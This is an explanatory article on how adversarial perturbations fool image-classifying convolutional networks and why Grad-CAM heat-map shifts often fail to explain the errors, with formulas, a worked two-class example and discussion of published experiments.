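# How Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations Shift the Image Regions Convolutional Networks Rely On, and What Grad-CAM Can Explain

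## Convolutional networks, adversarial perturbations and Grad-CAM

A convolutional neural network recognises patterns in images by passing small filters over them, layer after layer. The values in the filters come from training on labelled examples. These networks sort photographs into hundreds of categories with high accuracy, but a change too slight for a person to notice can make them output the wrong category. A small change computed to cause such an error is called an adversarial perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they found a perturbation for every image they tried, in every network they studied.

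Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, draws a heat map over an image to mark the regions that contribute to a network's score for one chosen class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM*, and researchers still use it a decade later. People who study adversarial perturbations often compare the maps for the clean and perturbed images and offer the shift in the bright area as an explanation of the error. Whether the shift explains the error depends on details of the network, the attack and how the map was computed, which the heat map doesn't show.

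### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue intensity. Image files usually store each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software rescales these to a range such as 0 to 1 before the network receives them.

The first layer slides its filters across the image's grid of pixel values. A filter is a small block of weights, often 3 by 3 pixels. At each position, the layer multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. A function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces any negative sum with zero. The output for one filter is a feature map, a grid of activations that are high where the filter's pattern occurs in the image and low elsewhere. Later layers do the same to the feature maps from the layer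 before, and at intervals the network shrinks the maps. The deep layers therefore hold many coarse maps that respond to things larger and more complicated than an edge or a patch of colour. In VGG-16, an older network common in this literature, the last convolutional layer produces maps of 14 by 14 cells. Each cell lines up with a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224-pixel image, although its value depends on a much wider area.

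The final layers reduce the feature maps to one number per class, the logit. In the simplest design the network averages each feature map over all its positions, then adds up the averages using a separate set of weights for each class. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network outputs the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a class's probability can fall sharply while its own logit barely changes, if another logit rises enough. This matters for heat maps because Grad-CAM computes them from a logit rather than a probability.

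### How an attack computes the perturbation

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that lies a very small distance from a real one and receives the wrong output. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three common measures of this distance, which are the number of pixels that differ, the Euclidean distance between the two images, and the largest change to any single value. Most of the experiments on heat maps use the largest change, and the limit on it is written as ε (epsilon). An attack with ε = 8/255 may raise or lower every colour value in the image by up to 8 steps out of 255.

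The simplest attack under such a limit is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct class, $\theta$ the network's parameters, and $J$ the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ contains one entry per pixel value, and the sign of each entry shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. FGSM uses only the sign, and in a single step moves every value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

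Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the surprising success of such a crude procedure to the number of inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel changes by more than ε. With 150,528 inputs, weights of magnitude 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the score moves by about 5.9, which is easily enough to reorder a set of logits. If the signs are chosen at random instead, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.015. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues found the same in practice. Perturbations with an average distortion of roughly 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the accuracy of two small digit classifiers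 to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either.

Deep networks are nonlinear, and attacks stronger than FGSM account for this. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) analysed projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the limit ε and takes many small FGSM-like steps. After each step, PGD moves any value that has gone past ε back to the limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches, without a preset limit, for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class. It minimises the perturbation's size plus a penalty that shrinks as that class's logit overtakes the others. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark for testing defences, so a heat-map study that uses only FGSM relies on a weak attack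 by current standards.

Using small images of digits and everyday objects, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses were nearly equal, but the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. One image thus has a great many adversarial perturbations of about the same strength and with little in common. This matters for heat maps, though the experiment had another purpose, because a heat map drawn after an attack describes only one of these perturbations.

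Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it predict a particular one. For a targeted attack with FGSM, the attacker computes the loss for the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower that loss. The goal affects what a heat map can show, because in a targeted attack the attacker chooses in advance which class will replace the correct one.

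Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the network. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) describes a white-box attacker as one who knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has no access to the parameters, but can submit images and watch the outputs, or compute a perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers to the target. Transfer often works, but the success rate varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues passed perturbed digits between six small classifiers, the share that fooled a classifier other than the one attacked ranged from 2% to 87.1%.

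### How small is imperceptible?

Adversarial perturbations have been called "imperceptible" from the start, but for a long time researchers judged this mainly by looking at their own images. The earliest perturbations were tiny. Szegedy and colleagues report an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, less than two steps out of 255. In the best-known FGSM example, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet with ε = 0.007, which on that network's input scale corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3 by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. But the limits gradually rose. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) allowed ε of up to 16 out of 255, on the ground that people would see such changes as slight noise, "if perceived at all".

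People can often see adversarial perturbations that are described as imperceptible. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked whether each one had been perturbed. Participants missed most perturbations of size 1/255 and 2/255. A majority spotted them from 4/255, and the detection rate passed 80% at 8/255, which is probably the most common size in the field.

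Other work puts the threshold higher. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that perturbations were hard to see at 4/255 and more pronounced above 8/255, though the researchers were judging their own images by eye. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which studies attacks on models that handle both images and text, people flagged only 27.4% of perturbed images at ε = 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

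The procedures differ enough to account for some of the spread. Redgrave and Czajka showed each participant a sample at 8/255, then ten photographs in five versions each, one clean and four perturbed, so participants had learned what to look for and could compare versions. The type of attack also matters. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* compares four attacks, all at ε = 16, and participants picked out 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from another. All 40 images were perturbed and each participant had to choose 20, so the rates average 50% whatever people could see and can only be used to rank the attacks.

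Image similarity scores support the same caution. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images and equals 1 when they are identical. *RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has mean SSIM values of 0.85 at ε = 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, and does not call any of these perturbations imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports 0.892 for its own attack at 8/255 and does not claim that the changes are invisible either. Perturbations with the same ε can therefore differ in how visibly they alter an image.

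Perturbations that people barely notice can still fool a convolutional network. In tests by Redgrave and Czajka, a ResNet50 (a widely used convolutional network) with ordinary training classified 73.72% of clean bird photographs correctly, but only 0.15% after an attack at 1/255, a level at which people notice almost nothing. At 8/255 or above, however, researchers running a heat-map experiment need evidence before they call its perturbations imperceptible.

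In a looser sense, a perturbation is imperceptible if people may see some noise but would never change the label, and the larger perturbations usually meet this definition. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that people made few errors in naming the objects even at ε = 16 out of 255. They also found that a perturbation can influence people slightly. Participants saw two differently perturbed copies of one picture and were asked which looked more like, say, a cat. At ε = 2 out of 255, they chose the copy that an attack had pushed towards that category on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to compute the perturbations agreed with the attack on 85.3% of trials.

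### How Grad-CAM builds a heat map

The user of Grad-CAM first chooses a class, and the remaining steps follow a fixed procedure. The class can be the correct one, the one the network predicts, or any other, because the network computes a logit for every class.

The method takes the feature maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last. Selvaraju and colleagues prefer this layer because its maps respond to object parts and still keep their spatial layout, which later layers lose. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $z_c$ for the logit of the chosen class. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients during training, gives the derivative of $z_c$ with respect to each activation, that is, how much the logit would rise per unit of extra activation at that position. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over all $N$ positions of a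 map, which yields one weight for the whole map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A feature map with a large positive weight is one whose activation raises the class's logit; a negative weight means that the activation lowers it. The method multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results position by position, and sets negative totals to zero:

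$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want only the features that support the class, and negative positions probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without this step, their maps sometimes spread beyond the object. For VGG-16, the result is a 14 by 14 grid of numbers, which software enlarges to the size of the image by interpolating smoothly between cells. This enlargement produces the soft-edged blobs seen in published figures. In a shorter paper, also called *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) also mention normalising the map for display. This typically stretches the values so that the highest point gets the hottest colour, which removes any information about how strong the original map was.

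Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, with no retraining, which largely explains its popularity. It is an approximation because averaging the derivatives discards differences in sensitivity between positions, so all the spatial detail comes from the activations. Experiments must determine its faithfulness, which is how well the result marks the regions that affect the output.

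Maps of the input gradient and of Integrated Gradients often appear beside Grad-CAM. The input gradient, $\partial z_c / \partial x$, measures how a tiny change in each pixel affects $z_c$. It is sharp but noisy, and *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) showed that it can fluctuate strongly between two images that look the same to a person and receive the same correct label. It can also miss an important feature whose effect has levelled off, because a further small change then makes little difference. Integrated Gradients addresses this by averaging the input gradient along a path from a blank reference image to the real one, then multiplying the average by the difference between the two images. Both methods score individual pixels, whereas Grad-CAM scores coarse cells of a deep layer, so a shift in one type of map need not appear in another.

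### A worked example on a 2×2 grid

A very small network shows what can go wrong when comparing two heat maps. Suppose its last convolutional layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, and it computes each class's logit by averaging each map and adding the averages, multiplied by that class's weights. The picture shows a heron at top left and a boat at bottom right. Map 1 has a value of 4 at top left, map 2 has a value of 4 at bottom right, and both are 0 everywhere else. The correct class, "heron", has weights of 1 for map 1 and 0.2 for map 2. The rival class, "boat", has weights of −0.5 for map 1 and 1 for map 2.

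Each map averages 1, so the heron's logit is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and the boat's is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. The network outputs "heron". An imperceptible perturbation then lowers the activation in map 1 from 4 to 2 and raises the one in map 2 from 4 to 5. The averages become 0.5 and 1.25, the heron's logit falls to 0.75, the boat's rises to 1.0, and the network outputs "boat". If these are the only two classes, the heron's probability falls from 67% to 44%.

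In a network of this design, the derivative of a logit is the class weight divided by 4 at every position of a map, so Grad-CAM's weights are also the class weights divided by 4. Before the ReLU, the cells of each heat map therefore add up exactly to the logit.

| Heat map | Top left | Bottom right | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, clean image | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Heron, perturbed image | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
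| Boat, clean image | −0.50 (0 after ReLU) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Boat, perturbed image | −0.25 (0 after ReLU) | 1.25 | 1.00 |

When Grad-CAM is applied to whichever class the network predicts, it maps the heron class for the clean image and the boat class for the perturbed one. The bright spot jumps from top left to bottom right entirely because the mapped class has changed. The heron map peaks at top left both before and after the attack, and the boat map peaks at bottom right both times. After normalisation, the two boat maps are identical. The jump is therefore not evidence that the perturbation drew the network's attention from the heron to the boat.

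The jump also points to the wrong corner as the main source of the change. The heron's score was 0.70 above the boat's before the attack and 0.25 below it afterwards, a change of 0.95. The top left accounts for 0.75 of this, because the weaker activation there lowers the heron's score by 0.50 and shrinks a negative contribution to the boat's score by 0.25. The bottom right accounts for only 0.20. Halving map 1 alone would change the output, with 0.75 for the boat against 0.70 for the heron, but raising map 2 alone would not. The boat's heat map is blank at top left in both pictures because the ReLU removes negative values, so it hides half of the boat's gain. Other numbers would give a less misleading result, but nothing in the method rules this one out, and a reader who sees only the heat maps cannot tell which case applies.

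### Regions of an image and regions of input space

In machine learning, a "decision region" usually means a set of inputs that all receive the same label, not a part of an image. Every possible 224-by-224 color image can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The network divides this space into regions, one for each class, separated by decision boundaries. An adversarial perturbation moves an image a short distance across one of these boundaries. Mądry and colleagues use the term in this sense when they write that a robust network needs a more complicated decision boundary.

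The regions in a heat map are areas of the image, such as the top left corner of a photograph or the area a face occupies. Every successful attack crosses a decision boundary by definition, but that doesn't mean the areas of the image that support a class have moved. In the heron and boat example, the label changed but the bright spot for each class stayed in the same place.

### Which class, compared with what, measured how

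Current papers choose the class to map in different ways. *STROKE* (2026), whose attack covers a small share of an image's pixels instead of faintly altering all of them, compares the clean image's heat map with the map for the adversarial prediction and reports that the maps often shift to different regions. If the clean map explains the original prediction, as is usual, this is the same comparison that was misleading in the toy example. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) always maps the attacker's target class, even for failed attacks, and warns that Grad-CAM does not establish causal contribution. A reported shift is hard to interpret without knowing whether each map is for the image's correct class (a true-class map) or the class the network currently outputs (a predicted-class map).

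A shift in the Grad-CAM map can be measured against the same class's map on the clean image, but that comparison alone cannot show whether the shift is related to the attack. Random noise of equal size, a different perturbation of the same image, or retraining the same network from a different random initialization may also move the map. If the map moves just as far in those cases, the shift is a poor explanation of the error.

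The size of the shift depends on how one measures it. Many papers rely on visual inspection of a few chosen images. Others compute SSIM between the two heat maps, or the distance between their peaks, and these measures can give different results. In the heron's map, for example, the peak stays in the same place and the raw value at bottom right rises only from 0.20 to 0.25, but after normalisation sets each map's peak to 1, the same cell appears to rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

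## A dog and a cat classified as an airliner

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on an adversarial image in the paper that introduced the method. They perturbed a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The boxer's probability fell from 0.40 to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰. They then drew a Grad-CAM map of the perturbed image for each animal, and each map still highlighted the correct one. In an early version of the paper, they concluded that this shows "the robustness of Grad-CAM to adversarial noise", but in the 2019 journal version they called Grad-CAM only "fairly robust".

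Grad-CAM can produce a good map of the boxer even when the network gives that class a probability near zero. The map depends only on the boxer's logit, while the probability depends on the logits of all the classes.

### Which logit moved?

Softmax ties the ratio of two probabilities to the difference between two logits:

$$\frac{p_{\text{airliner}}}{p_{\text{boxer}}} = e^{\,z_{\text{airliner}} - z_{\text{boxer}}}$$

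Because the airliner's probability is almost exactly 1, the difference is the natural logarithm of 1 / (1.1 × 10⁻²⁰), or about 46. The same calculation works for the other classes whose probabilities appear in the paper.

| Class | Probability, clean image | Probability, perturbed image | Logit gap below "airliner", perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | not reported | above 0.9999 | 0 |
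| Space shuttle | not reported | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11.5 |
| Tiger cat | 0.1 (early version), 0.2 (journal version) | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 37.3 |
| Boxer | 0.40 | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 46.0 |

A gap of 46 is very large. In *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), a code example for the Keras software library, the Xception network's top logit for a photograph of an elephant is 9.9. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, its top two logits differ by only 0.23. Logit scales differ between networks, so the comparison is rough.

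The gap alone doesn't show which logit moved. Suppose the boxer's logit was 15 on the clean image. If it stayed at 15 while the airliner's rose to 61, the boxer's probability would be near 10⁻²⁰. The probability would be the same if the airliner's logit finished at 15 and the boxer's fell to −31. If only the airliner's logit changed, the evidence for a boxer is as strong as before, and it is no surprise that the map still highlights the dog. If the boxer's logit fell instead, an intact map is much harder to reconcile with the idea that it explains the network's output.

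The attack also changed the logit for at least one of the animals. On the clean image, the boxer was two to four times as probable as the tiger cat, but on the perturbed image, the cat is about 5,900 times as probable as the boxer. A rise in the airliner's logit can't cause that, because it divides both animals' probabilities by the same factor. The difference between the two animal logits must have changed by 9 or 10, so at least one of them moved by more than 4.5. Both maps still look right despite this change.

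### Why the animal maps can look unharmed

Grad-CAM uses the gradient of a logit and ignores its value. Add a constant $b$ to the boxer's logit, so that $z'_c = z_c + b$, and the derivatives stay the same:

$$\frac{\partial z'_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The weights $\alpha_k^c$ are averages of these derivatives, so they and the map also stay the same. With $b = -46$ and the other logits fixed, the boxer's probability would drop from 0.40 to roughly 10⁻²⁰ with no change in its heat map.

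No attack on pixels works quite like this. The network's parameters are fixed, so a perturbation can change a logit only by changing the activations, and the activations enter the map. But the change can be spread over thousands of small shifts in the activations that add up to a large change in the logit, as Goodfellow and colleagues described for pixels. VGG-16 also has three dense layers between its last feature maps and its logits, so the cells of its heat maps need not add up to the logit as they did in the heron and boat network. A logit can therefore fall a long way without an equal fall in its map.

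Normalising a map for display also discards its overall strength. If an attack reduces every cell of the boxer map to a hundredth of its value, the normalised map stays the same. The Keras example by fchollet normalises its maps, and Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, calls this a standard step in CAM methods.

The lost raw peak of a map helps to tell whether an object is in the image, as another experiment in the Grad-CAM paper shows. Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps for a network's top five predictions and treated a class as absent if its map's highest value fell below a threshold. Grad-CAM was right 70.58% of the time when scored on both rejecting absent classes and pointing at present ones, compared with 60.30% for a competing method called c-MWP. The paper doesn't give the peaks for the boxer and the tiger cat before and after the attack, which would have been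 useful. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes a related problem in maps that show where a network detects a named concept. Scaling each map to its own range made the maps considerably brighter on images that didn't contain the concept.

### Maps that change when the output does not

Grad-CAM maps computed from logits can also change when the probabilities do not. Adding the same amount $t$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But if $t$ varies with the activations, its gradient contributes to every class's map.

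Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used this to make Grad-CAM misleading on VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16. They summed the activations at the top left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for any image. But its Grad-CAM maps highlight the top left corner whether the chosen class is a soccer ball, a maze or a dog.

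The 2020 paper *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* makes the same observation about gradients with respect to pixels and concludes that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". That conclusion is too strong for the airliner test. Nobody tampered with VGG-16, and the maps for the dog and the cat fall on the right animals, so the logits of an ordinary trained network evidently carry some information about location. The argument does establish that a class's logit map can't, by itself, explain a decision between classes.

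Taking the gradient of the probability instead would bring the rivals in. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out what this gradient looks like. On the perturbed photograph, where the airliner has nearly all the probability, their formula reduces to

$$\frac{\partial p_{\text{boxer}}}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \approx p_{\text{boxer}} \left( \frac{\partial z_{\text{boxer}}}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \frac{\partial z_{\text{airliner}}}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right)$$

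The term in brackets compares the two classes, and explaining the error requires that comparison. The factor in front of it is 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰, so the gradient is almost zero. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities but accept that Grad-CAM may work better with logits because of this near-zero gradient. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) keeps the comparison and avoids the tiny factor by mapping differences between logits.

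### What the test leaves unexplained

The result is good news for someone using Grad-CAM to find the boxer in the picture, since the attack doesn't spoil the map. But the map doesn't help explain why the network classified the picture as an airliner, because it was computed for a class the network has all but ruled out. Lerma and Lucas likewise note that Grad-CAM and similar methods seem good at locating an object but don't necessarily explain the network's output.

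Elsewhere in the same paper, Selvaraju and colleagues examined ordinary photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified. They used Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant, to map both the correct class and the predicted one, and found that many odd predictions had a reasonable explanation. For the adversarial image, however, the early version has maps only for the boxer and the cat.

The journal version fills part of the gap by adding maps of the perturbed image for "airliner" and for the runner-up, "space shuttle". Selvaraju and colleagues report that both seem to highlight the background. These maps are a useful control, because if every class's map highlighted the animals, we could learn little about boxers and cats from the boxer and cat maps. Cai runs a similar check on a picture with the same two animals, using a map for the class the network ranks least likely, an orchid called yellow lady's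 slipper. A good method should not highlight either animal for that class, and Cai argues that several relatives of Grad-CAM find objects when they should explain outputs.

The background still doesn't explain the error, because the paper has no airliner map for the clean image. Suggesting that the background resembles sky would be speculation. It may already have been the brightest part of the airliner map before the attack, in which case the attack didn't move the highlighted region. Showing what changed would require maps for an animal and for the airliner on both the clean and the attacked image, with their raw values.

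The test also covers only one photograph, and neither version of the paper names the attack or gives the size of the perturbation. Another small test on VGG-16 had a different result. *Eigen-CAM* (2020) attacked two ImageNet pictures with DeepFool, which looks for a very small perturbation that changes the label, and reports that the Grad-CAM maps changed. Eigen-CAM's own maps, which use the main pattern in the feature maps and ignore the classes, were almost identical before and after the attack. The paper infers that adversarial noise mostly affects the dense layers.

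That inference would fit the airliner result, since feature maps that survive an attack can still outline a dog well. But it is weak evidence, because the main pattern can stay the same while many smaller changes add up to a different label. And if each Grad-CAM map explained whichever class the network predicted, the maps may differ because the class changed, as with the heron and the boat. It is easy to compare maps for different classes by accident, because the Keras function by fchollet maps the top prediction unless the user specifies a class, and a successful attack changes the top prediction.

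### How faithful are the maps on clean images?

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested more directly whether Grad-CAM marks the regions that affect a class's score. They covered patches of an image, measured how much each one changed the score, and compared the results with the heat map. Over 2,510 everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, the average rank correlation was 0.254. A value of 1 would mean that the heat map and the covering test ranked all parts of the image in the same order of importance, and 0 would mean no relation. The average was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM (the older method that Grad-CAM generalises), and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation (which scores individual pixels).

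They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than earlier methods. The ranking supports this, although the lead over c-MWP is small and the paper gives no margin of error for it. The agreement is modest in absolute terms. With a rank correlation of 0.254, the heat map and the covering test would put two randomly chosen parts of an image in the same order roughly 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This supports the claim that bright areas tend to matter more than dark ones across many images, but it doesn't establish that the bright area of a single map caused a particular output.

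Some of the disagreement may come from the covering test itself. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) reports that the patches used to hide parts of an image introduce artefacts, which can mislead the comparison. Covering a patch is also a large change, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a tiny one, so even a perfect gradient would not match the test exactly. Agreement also varies with the task. On a network that answers questions about pictures, Selvaraju and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for Guided Backpropagation.

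The 2,510 images were also unperturbed. Selvaraju and colleagues say an explanation should hold for images very close to the original, as adversarial images are, but they didn't repeat the measurement on those. The airliner test can't replace that measurement, because Grad-CAM can locate the dog without locating what the boxer logit depends on.

Even without an attack, Grad-CAM can highlight regions that the network does not use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network similar to VGG-16 with some of its connections permanently set to zero, so that nothing in the bottom 24% of an image could affect the output. The network still placed the correct class among its top five guesses 87% of the time, but Grad-CAM highlighted parts of the blocked strip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute this to the single weight that Grad-CAM gives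 each feature map. If a feature map's activations in the upper part of the image support the class, its activations in the lower part get the same positive weight, even though the network never uses them.

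## How perturbations suppress one class and promote another

The airliner test did not show whether the attack had raised the airliner's logit or lowered the boxer's. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured the two effects separately and located each in the image. They used targeted attacks, so every perturbed image has both a true class and a target class. Their heat-map results come from ImageNet photographs and two networks from the mid-2010s, ResNet-101 and Inception v3.

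### Removing the perturbation one square at a time

Xu and colleagues divide the perturbed image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels. An image of 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size for Inception v3, has 529 of them. They restore the original pixels in one square, leave the perturbation in place everywhere else, and run the network again. This leave-one-out procedure, which can also serve to detect adversarial images, gives two scores for each square $i$:

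$$d_{0,i} = \max\{z_{t_0}(x' - \delta_i) - z_{t_0}(x'),\ \xi\}$$

$$d_{t,i} = \max\{z_t(x') - z_t(x' - \delta_i),\ \xi\}$$

Here $x'$ is the perturbed image, $\delta_i$ is the part of the perturbation inside the square, and $z_{t_0}$ and $z_t$ are the logits of the true and target classes. The score $d_{0,i}$ is how far the true class's logit recovers when the square is restored, so it measures suppression. The score $d_{t,i}$ is how far the target's logit drops, so it measures promotion. The small positive number $\xi$ stands in for any change that is negative or close to zero. The sum of the two scores is the square's overall sensitivity, $s_i$, and their ratio describes what the perturbation in that square mainly does:

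$$r_i = \log_2 \frac{d_{t,i}}{d_{0,i}}$$

This is the promotion-suppression ratio. When it is above 1, the perturbation in the square promotes the target class more than twice as strongly as it suppresses the true class. When it is below −1, suppression is more than twice as strong as promotion. Values from −1 to 1 count as balanced. Xu and colleagues chose these cut-offs to make the pictures easy to read, but others would also work.

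Suppose an attack makes a network classify a badger as a computer, and restoring one square raises the badger's logit from 3.0 to 3.2 and lowers the computer's from 9.0 to 8.4. Then $d_0$ is 0.2, $d_t$ is 0.6, the sensitivity is 0.8, and the ratio is log₂ 3, or about 1.58, so the square mainly promotes "computer". A square with changes of 0.5 for the badger and 0.1 for the computer has a ratio of about −2.32 and mainly suppresses "badger".

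The ratio doesn't measure the size of the effect. Changes of 0.002 and 0.006 also give 1.58, although that square's effect is a hundred times smaller. If the perturbation in a square hinders both suppression and promotion, both scores equal $\xi$ and the ratio is 0, so the square counts as balanced. The published overlays leave out the least sensitive squares, which avoids most of these problems.

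In a badger-to-computer example made with the Carlini–Wagner attack, most of the squares promoted "computer". In a photograph of a Japanese spaniel, the squares on the dog's face mainly suppressed the true class. When the target changed from "bullfrog" to "acoustic guitar" or "desktop computer", the pattern of promoting squares also changed.

These are single images, and the balance between the two effects varies. In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) split perturbations into groups of pixels and counted the groups that affected the true class's logit more than the target's. For three ResNets with ordinary training, 32% to 44% of the groups mainly lowered the true class's logit on a dataset of everyday objects, and 44% to 63% did on a dataset of bird species. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images,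 raised the share in all six comparisons. It is therefore not safe to describe attacks in general as either hiding the true object or adding a false one.

Wang and colleagues also found that the pixels of a perturbation interact, which can make leave-one-out scores misleading. If either of two squares is enough on its own to lower the badger's logit, restoring just one changes little, so both look unimportant. If the attack needs both squares, restoring either one undoes the whole effect, so the scores count that effect twice. To account for these interactions, Wang and colleagues estimate Shapley values, which average a pixel's contribution over many subsets of the other perturbed pixels. The groups of strongly interacting pixels they found did not match recognisable parts of the picture. In a photograph of a girl, one group covered her neck, her hair and other areas with no obvious connection.

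### Four heat maps on one scale

Xu and colleagues also mapped both the true class and the target class on both the clean and the perturbed image, which the airliner test did not do. In the badger example, the attack weakens the badger's region and strengthens the computer's. Another picture contains both a hamster and a cup, much like the picture with the heron and the boat. When the attack changes the label from "hamster" to "cup", the hamster's region fades and the cup's brightens.

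Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) show the same pattern in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* for an image of a monkey that a network misclassifies as a fish. They used a PGD attack with a perturbation size of 0.02 (about 5/255) and drew maps with three methods, including Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM.

Whether a reader can see the weakening depends on how the maps are scaled. Xu and colleagues divided all four badger maps by the largest value in any of them. The numbers from the heron and boat network illustrate the effect of using a shared maximum.

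| Heat map | Raw peak | Peak when each map has its own scale | Peak when all four share a scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, clean image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Heron, perturbed image | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Boat, clean image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Boat, perturbed image | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With separate scales, the heron's peak looks equally hot before and after the attack, although its value has halved; a shared scale shows the drop. The maps of the boxer and the tiger cat in the airliner test are good, but their values may have fallen in a similar way. That would make the two results compatible, but only the raw values could confirm the drop.

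Most of these maps come from CAM, Grad-CAM's predecessor, which works only on networks that end in global average pooling and a single linear layer, as the heron and boat network does. ResNet-101 and Inception v3 also end this way, and on such networks CAM and Grad-CAM give the same map before the ReLU. The results should therefore also hold for Grad-CAM on a ResNet, except for the negative values that Grad-CAM discards. They are less certain to hold for VGG-16 because of its dense layers.

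There is a catch in reading the four maps as an explanation. The cells of a CAM map add up to the class's logit, as they did for the heron and the boat. If an attack lowers the badger's logit, the badger's map has to lose at least that much across its cells. If the attack raises the computer's logit, the computer's map has to gain. Boopathy and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Let $D$ be half the sum of all the absolute cell changes in the two maps. For any successful attack from class $y$ to class $y'$,

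$$D \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_y(x) - z_{y'}(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the clean image. The proof needs only a few steps. The true-class map changes by at least as much as its logit falls, and the target map by at least as much as its logit rises. An attack succeeds only if the fall and the rise together close the original gap between the logits, so the two maps together must change by at least that gap. In the heron and boat network the gap was 0.70, which makes the bound 0.35. The actual value of $D$, counting negative cells, is 0.525.

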